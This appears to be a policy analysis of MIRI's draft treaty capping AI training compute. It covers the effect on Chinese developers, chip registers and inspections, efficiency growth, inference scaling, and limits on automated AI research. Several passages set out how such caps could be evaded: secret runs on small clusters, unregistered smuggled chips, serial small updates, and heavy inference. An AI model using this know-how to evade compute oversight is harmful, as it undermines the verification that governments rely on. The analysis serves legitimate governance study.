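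A cap of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, near the size of the largest Chinese training runs, would stop Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot from training on a larger scale but let them repeat almost everything they have done. Kimi K3 might exceed the cap, so Chinese negotiators would presumably ask for a slightly higher one. The American companies would give up much more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that Grok 4 took 25 times the proposed cap. Beijing might therefore welcome a cap that Washington would be reluctant to offer.

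Every model in the table exceeds the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴, including V4-Flash, the smaller and cheaper of DeepSeek's two V4 models. MIRI puts the price of a training run of this size at around a million dollars, so the cap would restrict not only frontier laboratories but also any carmaker, bank or provincial research institute that wanted its own general-purpose model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that already exceeded the cap by mid-2025. They defend setting a limit below existing levels by citing earlier arms treaties, such as the 1922 agreement by the great powers to scrap dozens of battleships and other large warships.

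### Keeping a model without training its successor

The cap in MIRI's draft agreement applies to training, and MIRI says explicitly that people could keep using models made before the agreement, whatever their size. A ministry that runs its services on V4-Pro could still do so in 2035. The draft could hardly have banned existing models, because developers have published the parameters of many of them and no government could recall every copy.

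The ministry could also adapt the model. Training V4-Pro takes about 2.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the ministry's engineers could train it on 34 billion tokens before they needed anyone's approval. They could train it on 340 billion before they reached the limit on post-training. A hospital would need more than a billion clinical notes of 300 tokens each to reach that limit, and ordinary adaptation of the kind AI Plus calls for would rarely come near it.

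More ambitious post-training would exceed the draft's post-training limit. DeepSeek made R1, its reasoning model, by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models differ by about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, six times the limit, and rounding in the estimates is too small to explain the gap. If the draft had been in force in 2024, DeepSeek could not have turned V3 into R1 by the same method. Agents depend on post-training to become reliable, so this clause could matter more to Chinese industry than the headline cap.

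The limit would also make old models harder to keep up to date. Continued training on recent text counts as post-training, and 340 billion tokens is only about 1% of what V4-Pro was originally trained on. Because the limit applies to each run, a developer might try to stay under it with a series of smaller updates. But each update above 10²² FLOP would need approval, which inspectors could refuse if they suspected evasion.

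Developers could still build new models under the 10²⁴ cap, but the models would have to be smaller or trained less. A model with V4-Flash's 13 billion active parameters could train on 12.8 trillion tokens, compared with the 32 trillion that DeepSeek used. At first it would probably be worse than the V4-Flash that companies already had, so they would keep using V4-Flash. The main loss from the cap would then be the improvements that new models would otherwise have brought.

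### Models built for one job

Much of the AI used in industry consists of narrower models that steer cars, forecast the weather or detect production-line faults. We can use the counting rule to estimate how large such a model could be before a cap affected it. For models that don't process text, a token is any piece of data that passes through the parameters, such as a patch of an image or one cell of a weather map. The rule is less accurate for these models because some designs apply the same parameters several times to each piece.

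The table shows how many trillions of tokens a model of each size could train on before reaching the monitoring threshold or one of the three caps.

| Active parameters | 10²² (monitoring) | 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 17 | 1,700 | 33,000 | 1.7 million |
| 1 billion | 1.7 | 170 | 3,300 | 170,000 |
| 16 billion | 0.1 | 10 | 210 | 10,000 |
| 100 billion | 0.017 | 1.7 | 33 | 1,700 |

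A model trained on 33 trillion tokens, as V4-Pro was, would need more than about 5 billion active parameters to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, and more than about 100 billion to exceed 2 × 10²⁵. A model that recognises speech on a phone or inspects welds beside a conveyor belt usually has to be smaller than 5 billion parameters, because it must respond quickly on cheap hardware. Weather and protein models can run in data centres and could be larger, but the supply of measurements and known sequences to train them on is limited. All of these models would almost certainly fall under a cap of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and most would fall under a cap of 10²⁴.

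Image generators are somewhat closer to the cap. Zhipu's GLM-Image has 16 billion parameters, according to Epoch AI, and a model of that size could train on 10 trillion tokens before reaching 10²⁴ FLOP.

Driving is the application most likely to need more training compute. The model inside the car has to be small, but a manufacturer may train a much larger one in a data centre to teach it, and a fleet of cars records vast amounts of video. Observatory Agent Phenomenology, an unsigned online digest, says that Huawei has committed 80 billion yuan ($11.7 billion) over five years to training its driving AI. If that unconfirmed figure is right, a year's budget would pay for more than 2,000 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP at MIRI's price, although much of the money would surely go on smaller experiments. The draft lets the treaty's technical body grant carve-outs for self-driving vehicles, apparently with this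 difficulty in mind.

The draft's separate limits for post-training and training from scratch create a problem for robotics. Developers often start from a general model that can already process images and instructions, and then train it to move a robot's arms. Under the draft this would be post-training, with a limit of 10²³ FLOP. A company that trained the same robot model from scratch could use ten times as much.

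The monitoring threshold would burden most application developers more than any of the caps. A 16-billion-parameter model reaches 10²² FLOP after training on about 100 billion tokens, a modest amount of data. Its developer would be in no danger of breaking the cap but would still have to open its code and data to foreign inspectors.

### What the inspectors would need to find

A lower cap is harder to police because a cheat needs fewer chips to break it. Assuming H100s at half use in 16-bit arithmetic, a secret run would need a cluster of about this size:

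| Cap (FLOP) | Chips for a three-month run | Chips for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 260,000 | 64,000 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 5,200 | 1,300 |
| 10²⁴ | 260 | 64 |

Using 8-bit arithmetic would halve the number of chips needed. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find from their buildings and power use, and that those with 10,000 are probably easy to find too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. By these estimates, intelligence agencies could police a cap of 10²⁷ mostly from outside. With a cap of 2 × 10²⁵, they would catch a developer who trained quickly but might miss one who was willing to take a year. The chips for a run that broke the 10²⁴ cap could fit in an ordinary server room.

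The draft deals with this by putting nearly all AI chips on a register. Within 120 days, each country would declare the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above the limit, with serial numbers where available. It would update the list at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until an inspector had certified its destruction.

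This would be a very large undertaking for China. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into the country through 2025, roughly a third of its total compute, which implies a stock of about two million. The true number smuggled could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The owners of smuggled chips would have a reason to leave them off a register that American officials could read, because investigators might use the serial numbers to trace the suppliers. Beijing would probably want an amnesty, or some relaxation of American export controls, before it made the owners come forward.

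Inspectors would also have to look beyond the well-known laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google's and Meta's AI laboratories together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest belonged to cloud companies, other businesses and governments, and AI Plus is meant to add many more such users in China.

The chip rule would also cover companies that only want to run a model. A cluster is covered if it has more memory than 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes, even if its processors are slow. Kimi K3, the largest Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1,400 gigabytes if each were compressed to half a byte. A hospital or factory that wanted to run it on its own premises would therefore need a declared and inspected site. It could instead rent capacity in a monitored data centre. Scher and colleagues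 do not consider this a heavy burden, because so many companies already rent, but it would be heavier for a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records off site.

### Telling training from inference

After finding the chips, inspectors would have to establish what they were being used for. With 2025 methods, chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips running one. Inspectors could measure network traffic, power use and heat, or rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. They could also require slower cables between chips, so that a data centre could run models but not train large ones. Slower cables could also degrade the service, because a model as big as Kimi K3 has to be spread over many chips that constantly pass results to one another.

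Finding training in progress would do little to prove a violation, since companies are entitled to train below the cap. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most research compute goes to experiments and other work besides the final run, even at developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai. Inspectors would have to decide which jobs belonged to the same model and add up their compute. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledges that verification is hard because benign uses are difficult to separate from dangerous ones.

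Inspections might be easier for a while because China uses different chips for different work. Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely to pre-train large models, so inspectors could start with the big Nvidia clusters and give less attention to sites full of Huawei chips. Those sites are also still fairly small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. This approach would stop working once Huawei's chips were good enough for frontier training, which is what Beijing is trying to achieve.

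Inspectors would need continuous access to the sites until engineers develop tamper-proof monitoring inside the chips, which Scher and colleagues think would take another two to five years. If inspectors could not resolve their doubts about a group of chips, the owner would have to switch it off, and a city government that ran services on those chips would lose those services. China could protect itself to some extent, as it would share control of the treaty's executive council with the United States and could veto the technical body's decisions. A smaller applications-focused state would have no veto unless the council admitted it as a member.

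### Trade secrets

Before starting a training run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to show the treaty's inspectors all of its training code and data. American and Chinese officials at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. A Chinese carmaker would therefore be submitting its plans to the American government, whose car industry competes with it, and American firms would be submitting theirs to the Chinese government.

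The draft requires access to data to be supervised and logged, bars inspectors from taking storage devices away, and allows more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. But these safeguards can't make an engineer forget a competitor's code after reading it. DeepSeek would lose less than most, because its V4 report already describes the model's design and training settings in detail. Inspectors would still see everything, though, including the data, which the report describes only in broad categories.

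Inspectors would need to read the code because the draft also limits monitored runs to approved training methods. If it capped compute without restricting methods, they would need to know only the number of operations, and the developer could keep most of its secrets. Inspectors could estimate that number from the number of chips, their running time and their power use, and use occasional reruns to catch false declarations.

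A higher cap would also spare most customers of commercial data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose identity checks on buyers of computing power, like those banks run on their clients, followed by audits like those of tax offices. Under a cap of 2 × 10²⁵, a cloud company might have to report only customers who rented more than about 500 chips for months at a time. That threshold is low enough to catch most year-long training runs in 8-bit arithmetic. Those customers would include Alibaba, DeepSeek, some carmakers and perhaps a few ministries, but hardly any hospitals or factories.

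## Capability growth under a fixed compute cap

Under a compute cap, developers would keep learning to get more out of each operation. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If it improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of C FLOP permits a model that would originally have taken

C × gᵗ

FLOP to train. The number in the treaty stays the same while the models it allows get better.

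The largest known run, for Grok 4, used 500 times the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. A capped run will match it after

t = ln 500 / ln g

years. The clock starts in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, because improvements in methods since then are what close the gap.

| Efficiency gain per year | Years for a 10²⁴ run to match Grok 4 | Date | Years for a 2 × 10²⁵ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 | Early 2031 | 2.9 |
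| 6× | 3.5 | Start of 2029 | 1.8 |
| 16× | 2.2 | Autumn 2027 | 1.2 |
| 60× | 1.5 | Start of 2027 | 0.8 |

The draft's cap would keep models below Grok 4's level for several years at the slowest rate of capability growth, but at the fastest rate it would fail almost as soon as it took effect.

### Where the rates come from

The oldest figure, 3×, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two text-prediction tests. It found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a 2.8× efficiency gain each year. The conference version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, equivalent to yearly gains of 64× to about 1.5×. The data cover only pre-training, the initial training run, and end before the first reasoning models, so the figure is best treated as a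 historical estimate.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at 6×. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since members of a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 each year. The weak point is k, which rests on only 12 models. Depending on the family, the answer ranges from 1× to 50×.

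The two highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Scher used a simpler method. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, Scher found each model that had reached the score with less compute than any earlier model and drew a line through them. The compute needed fell by 16× a year on the median line and by about 60× on a weighted average of the lines. Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the draft's cap, and it outperformed a model that Alibaba had released 7.5 months earlier and trained with ten times as much compute.

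Individual lines ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, which is hard to take seriously. A critic commenting on the post on the forum LessWrong blamed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, which used a lot of compute for what they could do. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted this but still considered the method unreliable, although the critic's own forecast for one score over the following year implied a fall of about 13×. Scher's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

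Anson Ho, who led the papers behind the 3× and 6× figures, has since raised his best guess to 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50× (*The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI, 2026). At 10×, a 10²⁴ run would match Grok 4 after 2.7 years. At 2× it would take nine years, and at 50× nineteen months. That range is too wide for any government to responsibly fix a number for a decade.

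Scher's rates also measure catch-up, meaning how quickly a model trained with less compute reaches a level that another model has already reached. That is the right measure for matching Grok 4, but it probably overstates how fast capped developers would reach something new. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues is more useful for that. It estimates that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed, compared with 0.55 at the actual frontier. (GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are about 0.55 units apart.) So a cap at the level of today's largest runs would cut the pace of progress by nearly half. A capability that would otherwise arrive in two years would take about 3.7, a delay of 1.7 years. But the fixed-compute figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so the delay could be anywhere from ten weeks to nine years.

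### Why the formula may overstate the growth

The formula C × gᵗ assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) flags this assumption, and there is some evidence against it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without various innovations. Most innovations helped about equally at every size, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, the transformer needed 6 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶.

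If this is right, much of the apparent progress came from companies using more compute, which a cap would prevent. Epoch AI works out a rate of about 2.2× a year from these results. At that rate, it would be almost eight years before a 10²⁴ FLOP run could match Grok 4. However, Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only up to 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found no statistically significant change in the return to compute over time, although all its estimates suggested an increase. Ho also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is roughly the situation a fixed cap would create. He attributes the improvement mainly to better data.

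A cap could slow efficiency research too, since researchers need compute for their experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Either the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 or eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of them, and a quarter needed almost no computation.

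Barnett could count only published experiments, so his figures omit the failures and much of the later testing at scale. The compute needed to develop an innovation is also growing by about 2.5× a year. By 2028 the median innovation, excluding those that need almost no compute, would take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. But that total covers all the runs behind a paper, while the draft treaty's cap applies to each run separately, so a laboratory could do the same research in a dozen smaller runs. Slowing efficiency research much further would require restricting the research itself.

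### More inference per task

A developer can also leave a model as it is and let it work longer on each task, by reasoning at greater length or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP if it used 10,000 times the usual inference compute. It would need about 7,000 times the usual amount to match Grok 4.

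The hardware needed for heavy inference depends on the number of tasks. A capped model with 13 billion active parameters uses 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP for a thousand-token answer. Using 7,000 times as much compute for that answer would keep one H100 at 50% utilization busy for about six minutes. A million such answers a day would need more than 4,000 H100s. Heavy inference therefore takes little hardware for someone with a few very valuable tasks, but a lot for a government that wants to serve the whole population.

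Ord's rule has limits. Many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't help, and he thinks a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it. Raising a plateau takes research, though laboratories have been doing it quickly. OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Even below the plateau, returns diminish. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) derive the usual experimental pattern, in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If a tenfold increase adds five percentage points, the next five points require another tenfold increase.

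The gains are largest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Hacking is one of these tasks, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Scher cites an experiment in which language models developed working exploits for about $24 each. Even if each exploit took a hundred times as much inference, the price would not deter a serious attacker.

These gains overlap with the efficiency rates above, so multiplying the two would count some of the improvement twice. Scher scored reasoning models at their highest effort, which means part of the 16× to 60× a year comes from extra inference.

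### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Reinforcement learning after the main training run taught models to use long reasoning well. Epoch AI estimates that the gain from the early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests was equivalent to roughly 10× more training compute, or about two years of progress at 3× a year. Developers have already made that gain, but outsiders cannot tell how much more is to come because companies publish too little about their post-training compute to establish a trend. The draft's separate limit on post-training would restrict this route, which a treaty that capped only the initial run would leave open.

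Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, saves even more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and used about 3% of the compute. Under a cap, the teachers would be the large models from before the treaty, some of which anyone can download. But Epoch AI notes that distillation doesn't let developers exceed the best capability already available. Capped models would approach the old frontier quickly, and then distillation would stop improving them. This is close to ideal for an applications-focused state, since its factories would get small, cheap models nearly as good as the old large ones. Distillation would increase the danger only to the extent that the old frontier models were already dangerous.

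Ord describes a loop that may offer a way past that ceiling. A developer runs a model with a large amount of inference, trains a new model to produce the improved answers directly, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, starting from random play. Within 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and it stopped improving after about 40 days. Its final network played at roughly professional level even without searching ahead.

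Ord doesn't know whether the loop would work for language models, whose tasks mostly lack a measure of success as clear as winning a game. If it did, a training cap would miss much of the compute, because generating the improved answers is inference and only the retraining would count. The draft's post-training limit would still allow more than a trillion tokens per round for a 13-billion-parameter model.

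### A cap that falls each year

The obvious fix is to lower the cap as methods improve. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early proposal for an international AI body, called for such adjustments. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, agrees that the cap must fall but expects the approach to fail eventually, for example once a single consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model.

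To hold capability constant, negotiators would divide the cap by g every year. The table shows the result for a cap that starts at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model sizes are the largest a developer could train on 10 trillion tokens.

| Years | Cap falling 3× a year | Largest model | Cap falling 10× a year | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 330 billion | 2 × 10²⁵ | 330 billion |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 37 billion | 2 × 10²³ | 3.3 billion |
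| 4 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 4 billion | 2 × 10²¹ | 33 million |
| 6 | 2.7 × 10²² | 460 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 330,000 |

Developers need less compute each year for the same result, so in theory a falling cap would have very little effect on applications, but the savings would not reach every kind of model equally. Better text data does not improve a model that inspects welds, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, small models gain less from new methods than large ones do. The cap would first affect a few frontier laboratories, then carmakers and robot companies, and eventually developers of speech and inspection models, although none of their models had become more dangerous.

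Errors in g also compound. If negotiators assumed 3× a year and the true rate was 10×, the effective cap would rise about 400-fold in five years. The opposite mistake would make the cap 400 times tighter than necessary. A state with many application developers would push for the lower rate and could cite respectable research to support it.

Inspection would also become harder every year. If the draft's cap of 10²⁴ fell by a factor of three each year, it would be about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, below the level at which the draft requires approval. A single H100 could exceed that cap in about three months.

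### Limits that count inference

A second fix is to include inference in the limit. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI in use, finds that none of the main compute thresholds, including the one in the EU's AI Act, covers inference.

Suppose a treaty set a combined ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP using Ord's rule. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so its users could apply up to about 28 times the ordinary amount of inference to each task. If an ordinary answer is a thousand tokens, the limit would be about 28,000 tokens per task. An agent repairing a large program or working through a long tax case could easily need more than that. From the first day, the ceiling would restrict the agents that AI Plus is supposed to spread.

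Ord sees a more basic problem with such a threshold, since it depends partly on how people use a model. He suggests that regulators could instead keep a high threshold for training and add a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This would be simpler to enforce, but if the lower threshold were used as a ban, it would cover DeepSeek-R1 and most other leading Chinese reasoning models.

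Limiting a country's total inference would be even worse for an applications-focused state, since most of its computing would be inference. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues report that inference already made up 60% of Google's machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021. A limit would also do little to constrain small groups. If a project that would ordinarily use a million tokens used 7,000 times as much inference, the 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored could finish it in under seven hours, provided the work divided neatly among them. The ministry with a million users, however, would need thousands of chips and would be easy to catch.

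Governments could monitor what people use inference for instead of how much they use. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on AI in use, and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial service. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. The ratings are Ansari's own, and a second rater checked seven of them. Beijing could probably use these tools to supervise its cloud companies, but Washington couldn't rely on them to check the Chinese government's own compliance. These tools would also expose users' queries, including those of patients and officials, to whoever did the monitoring.

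In *The Closing Window*, Barnett prefers to leave inference on existing models alone because states would then give up less by accepting restraint. He would monitor inference only if someone had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Monitoring would be very difficult at that point, since a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few.

### Limits based on tested capability

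A treaty could forbid models that pass a test of some dangerous skill, such as attacking a power grid, instead of counting operations. Better methods would not weaken this limit, because it applies to what a model can do. It would also spare most applications, because a weather model, for example, would not need such a test.

General-purpose programming agents are the main exception. The skills that help an agent repair software also help it find weaknesses in software, so a strict limit on cyber capabilities could deprive industry of some of its most useful tools. Testing would also be expensive. A model might fail a test for a dangerous capability with ordinary inference but pass it with 10,000 times as much, or after a few more weeks of reinforcement learning, and testers would have to try both.

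A more serious problem is that a laboratory may discover a dangerous skill only after training, when the model already exists. Barnett says that nobody can reliably prove that a developer has deleted every copy. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Inspectors would therefore have to test the model repeatedly during training and stop the run before it reached the limit. This would require good tests, and Barnett considers the existing ones poor at measuring risk.

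Broader measurements of capability might at least help to set a falling cap. In simulations, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it raised false alarms 38% of the time on average. If its companies lost part of their compute allowance after every alarm, a government would soon stop trusting the method.

The workable arrangement that least burdens an applications-focused state is probably to use a compute threshold to decide which models need testing and to prohibit only those that fail. Ansari likewise considers thresholds useful for screening but not enough on their own. The threshold would still have to fall as methods improved, and after a few years it would cover the carmaker's model. But the carmaker would then have to pay for a test rather than lose the model, as it would under a falling cap.

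## Restrictions on AI research and its automation

A compute cap weakens as AI methods improve, so MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research that improves those methods. States could write such a restriction as a topic ban, which makes certain research illegal whoever does it, even a professor working at a whiteboard. They could instead write it as a limit on automated AI research, which leaves people free to study what they like but restricts how much of the work they may hand over to AI systems.

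The draft treaty restricts research by topic, banning some work and allowing other "controlled" work only under monitoring (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). The main targets are research on frontier AI and general-purpose capabilities, and possibly the design of better AI chips. Scher says states may also want to ban work that would undermine inspections, such as better ways to train one model across scattered data centres. Each government would have to prevent the banned work. The draft does not specify penalties, but Scher thinks they could include prison.

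The table shows how the two terms would probably treat the same pieces of work.

| Work | Topic ban | Limit on automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital's engineers adapt an existing model with a published method | Allowed | Allowed |
| A factory's coding agent rewrites its stock-control software | Allowed | Allowed |
| A laboratory's agents search for new battery materials | Allowed | Allowed |
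| DeepSeek's staff invent a model design that needs less compute | Forbidden | Allowed |
| DeepSeek's agents invent the same design | Forbidden | Restricted |

### When the feedback sustains itself

AI systems that help with AI research create a feedback loop. Better methods produce a more capable model, which then helps researchers to find more methods. The loop need not lead to faster and faster progress, because good ideas also get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of the evaluation organisation METR and eight other economists, calls an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in the number of researchers or the amount of compute. This happens when

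return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The return to research is the eventual gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. The other two terms measure how much research effort increases when models improve, and how much models improve when methods improve.

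Cunningham and his co-authors calculate that the product exceeds 1 if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop has about 60% of the strength needed for the product to exceed 1.

Even at a strength of 0.6, the feedback would multiply the gain from a lasting increase in research effort by 2.5. The effort would improve the models, and the better models would add 0.6 times the original gain, then 0.36 times, and so on. At a strength of 0.9, the total would be ten times the original gain. A rule that kept AI out of AI research would prevent all but the original gain, so it would prevent far more if the loop were close to sustaining itself.

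Both the 9% and the 15% are uncertain. The 9% rests on reports of how much AI helps engineers. The 15% depends on the return to research. Published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency include both threefold and tenfold, and the tenfold rate implies a return about twice as high, so the 15% could be wrong by a factor of two. If the true threshold were 7.5%, the 9% would exceed it and the acceleration would already be sustaining itself. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call their calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

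The acceleration might also be narrow. AI may soon become very good at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while the broader skills that most of the economy needs improve no faster than before. A state that wanted AI for its hospitals would then lose little by slowing the loop. But AI would also get better at hacking, so even a narrow acceleration could be dangerous.

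Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition from a model of successive development cycles. The "reproduction number" is

R = χ × a / σ

where a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives review, testing and training to reach the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. If R is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If R is below 1, gains fade. R can also fall back below 1 later, as the remaining ideas become harder to find.

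In this model, some rules slow the loop and others could stop it. Suppose R is 1.2, a development cycle takes six months, and research within each cycle is fast. A gain then doubles in about 23 months. A rule that stretched the cycle to a year would lengthen the doubling time to about 46 months, but gains would still grow. A rule that reduced χ by a quarter, perhaps because reviewers rejected more of the AI's work, would lower R to 0.9, below the level of 1 needed for gains to keep growing. Less compute would slow progress without changing R, unless a shortage of experiments also prevented good ideas from reaching the next model.

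Laboratories also learn from one another. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own and each gains another 0.4 from the other's progress, the pair has an R of 1.1. Chinese developers publish many of their models and methods, and AI Plus encourages open-source AI. A limit applied to each laboratory separately could miss a feedback loop that runs through all of them.

### How much of the research AI does

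Most measurements of automated AI research come from the companies that are automating it. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, or "leads", the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where Claude at least collaborated, and none was at AL5. The company's most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time.

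Anthropic compiled these figures from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

The share of work that Claude leads is also weak evidence of the pace of research, since the tasks it leads may not be the ones that limit that pace. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is Anthropic's own judgement, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised the February edition of the report, noting that staff are poor at estimating such effects in surveys.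 METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

OpenAI's figures show a similar rise in use. Its median researcher spent almost nothing on coding agents in February 2026 and roughly $600 a day by late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. Most of the increase came after late July. Willison's best guess is that staff gained access then to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

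METR ran a more direct test with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work. It gave six AI models the highly optimised code from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for a speedup of about 4%. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions. This is somewhat reassuring, but agents may do better on code with more left to improve, and newer models may do better on the same code.

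No Chinese laboratory appears to have published comparable figures. The nearest evidence is a remark in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) by a professor from China, who said that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and just want to make money with AI. This is one person's impression from 2025, and it fits poorly with the stated ambitions of DeepSeek and Alibaba. But if Chinese laboratories do automate less of their research, a limit on that automation would initially restrict American companies much more. Beijing would then have a reason to agree to a limit early, while its own companies had little to give up.

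### What researchers think of red lines

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, before most of the growth that Anthropic and OpenAI describe. They report that 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) count only 14 researchers in the survey's own chart who rated it a serious or primary risk. By either count, a majority took the risk seriously, and only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

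The participants disagreed about red lines, which are limits whose crossing should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Even supporters saw difficulties. The more precisely a government defines the line, the less it corresponds to the danger. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a model can reach it without being able to improve itself. A broad definition can cover too much. One participant observed that even a compiler optimisation, a change that makes software run faster, could count as self-improvement. Another expected verification to be "a nightmare".

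Timing was also a worry, because a threshold that comes too early may block useful work and one that comes too late is useless. One researcher suspected that near-term thresholds would not matter much. If governments had set a threshold in 2025 at AI leading a tenth of a company's research, for example, Anthropic would have crossed it within a year by its own index, but the index could not have shown whether that was dangerous.

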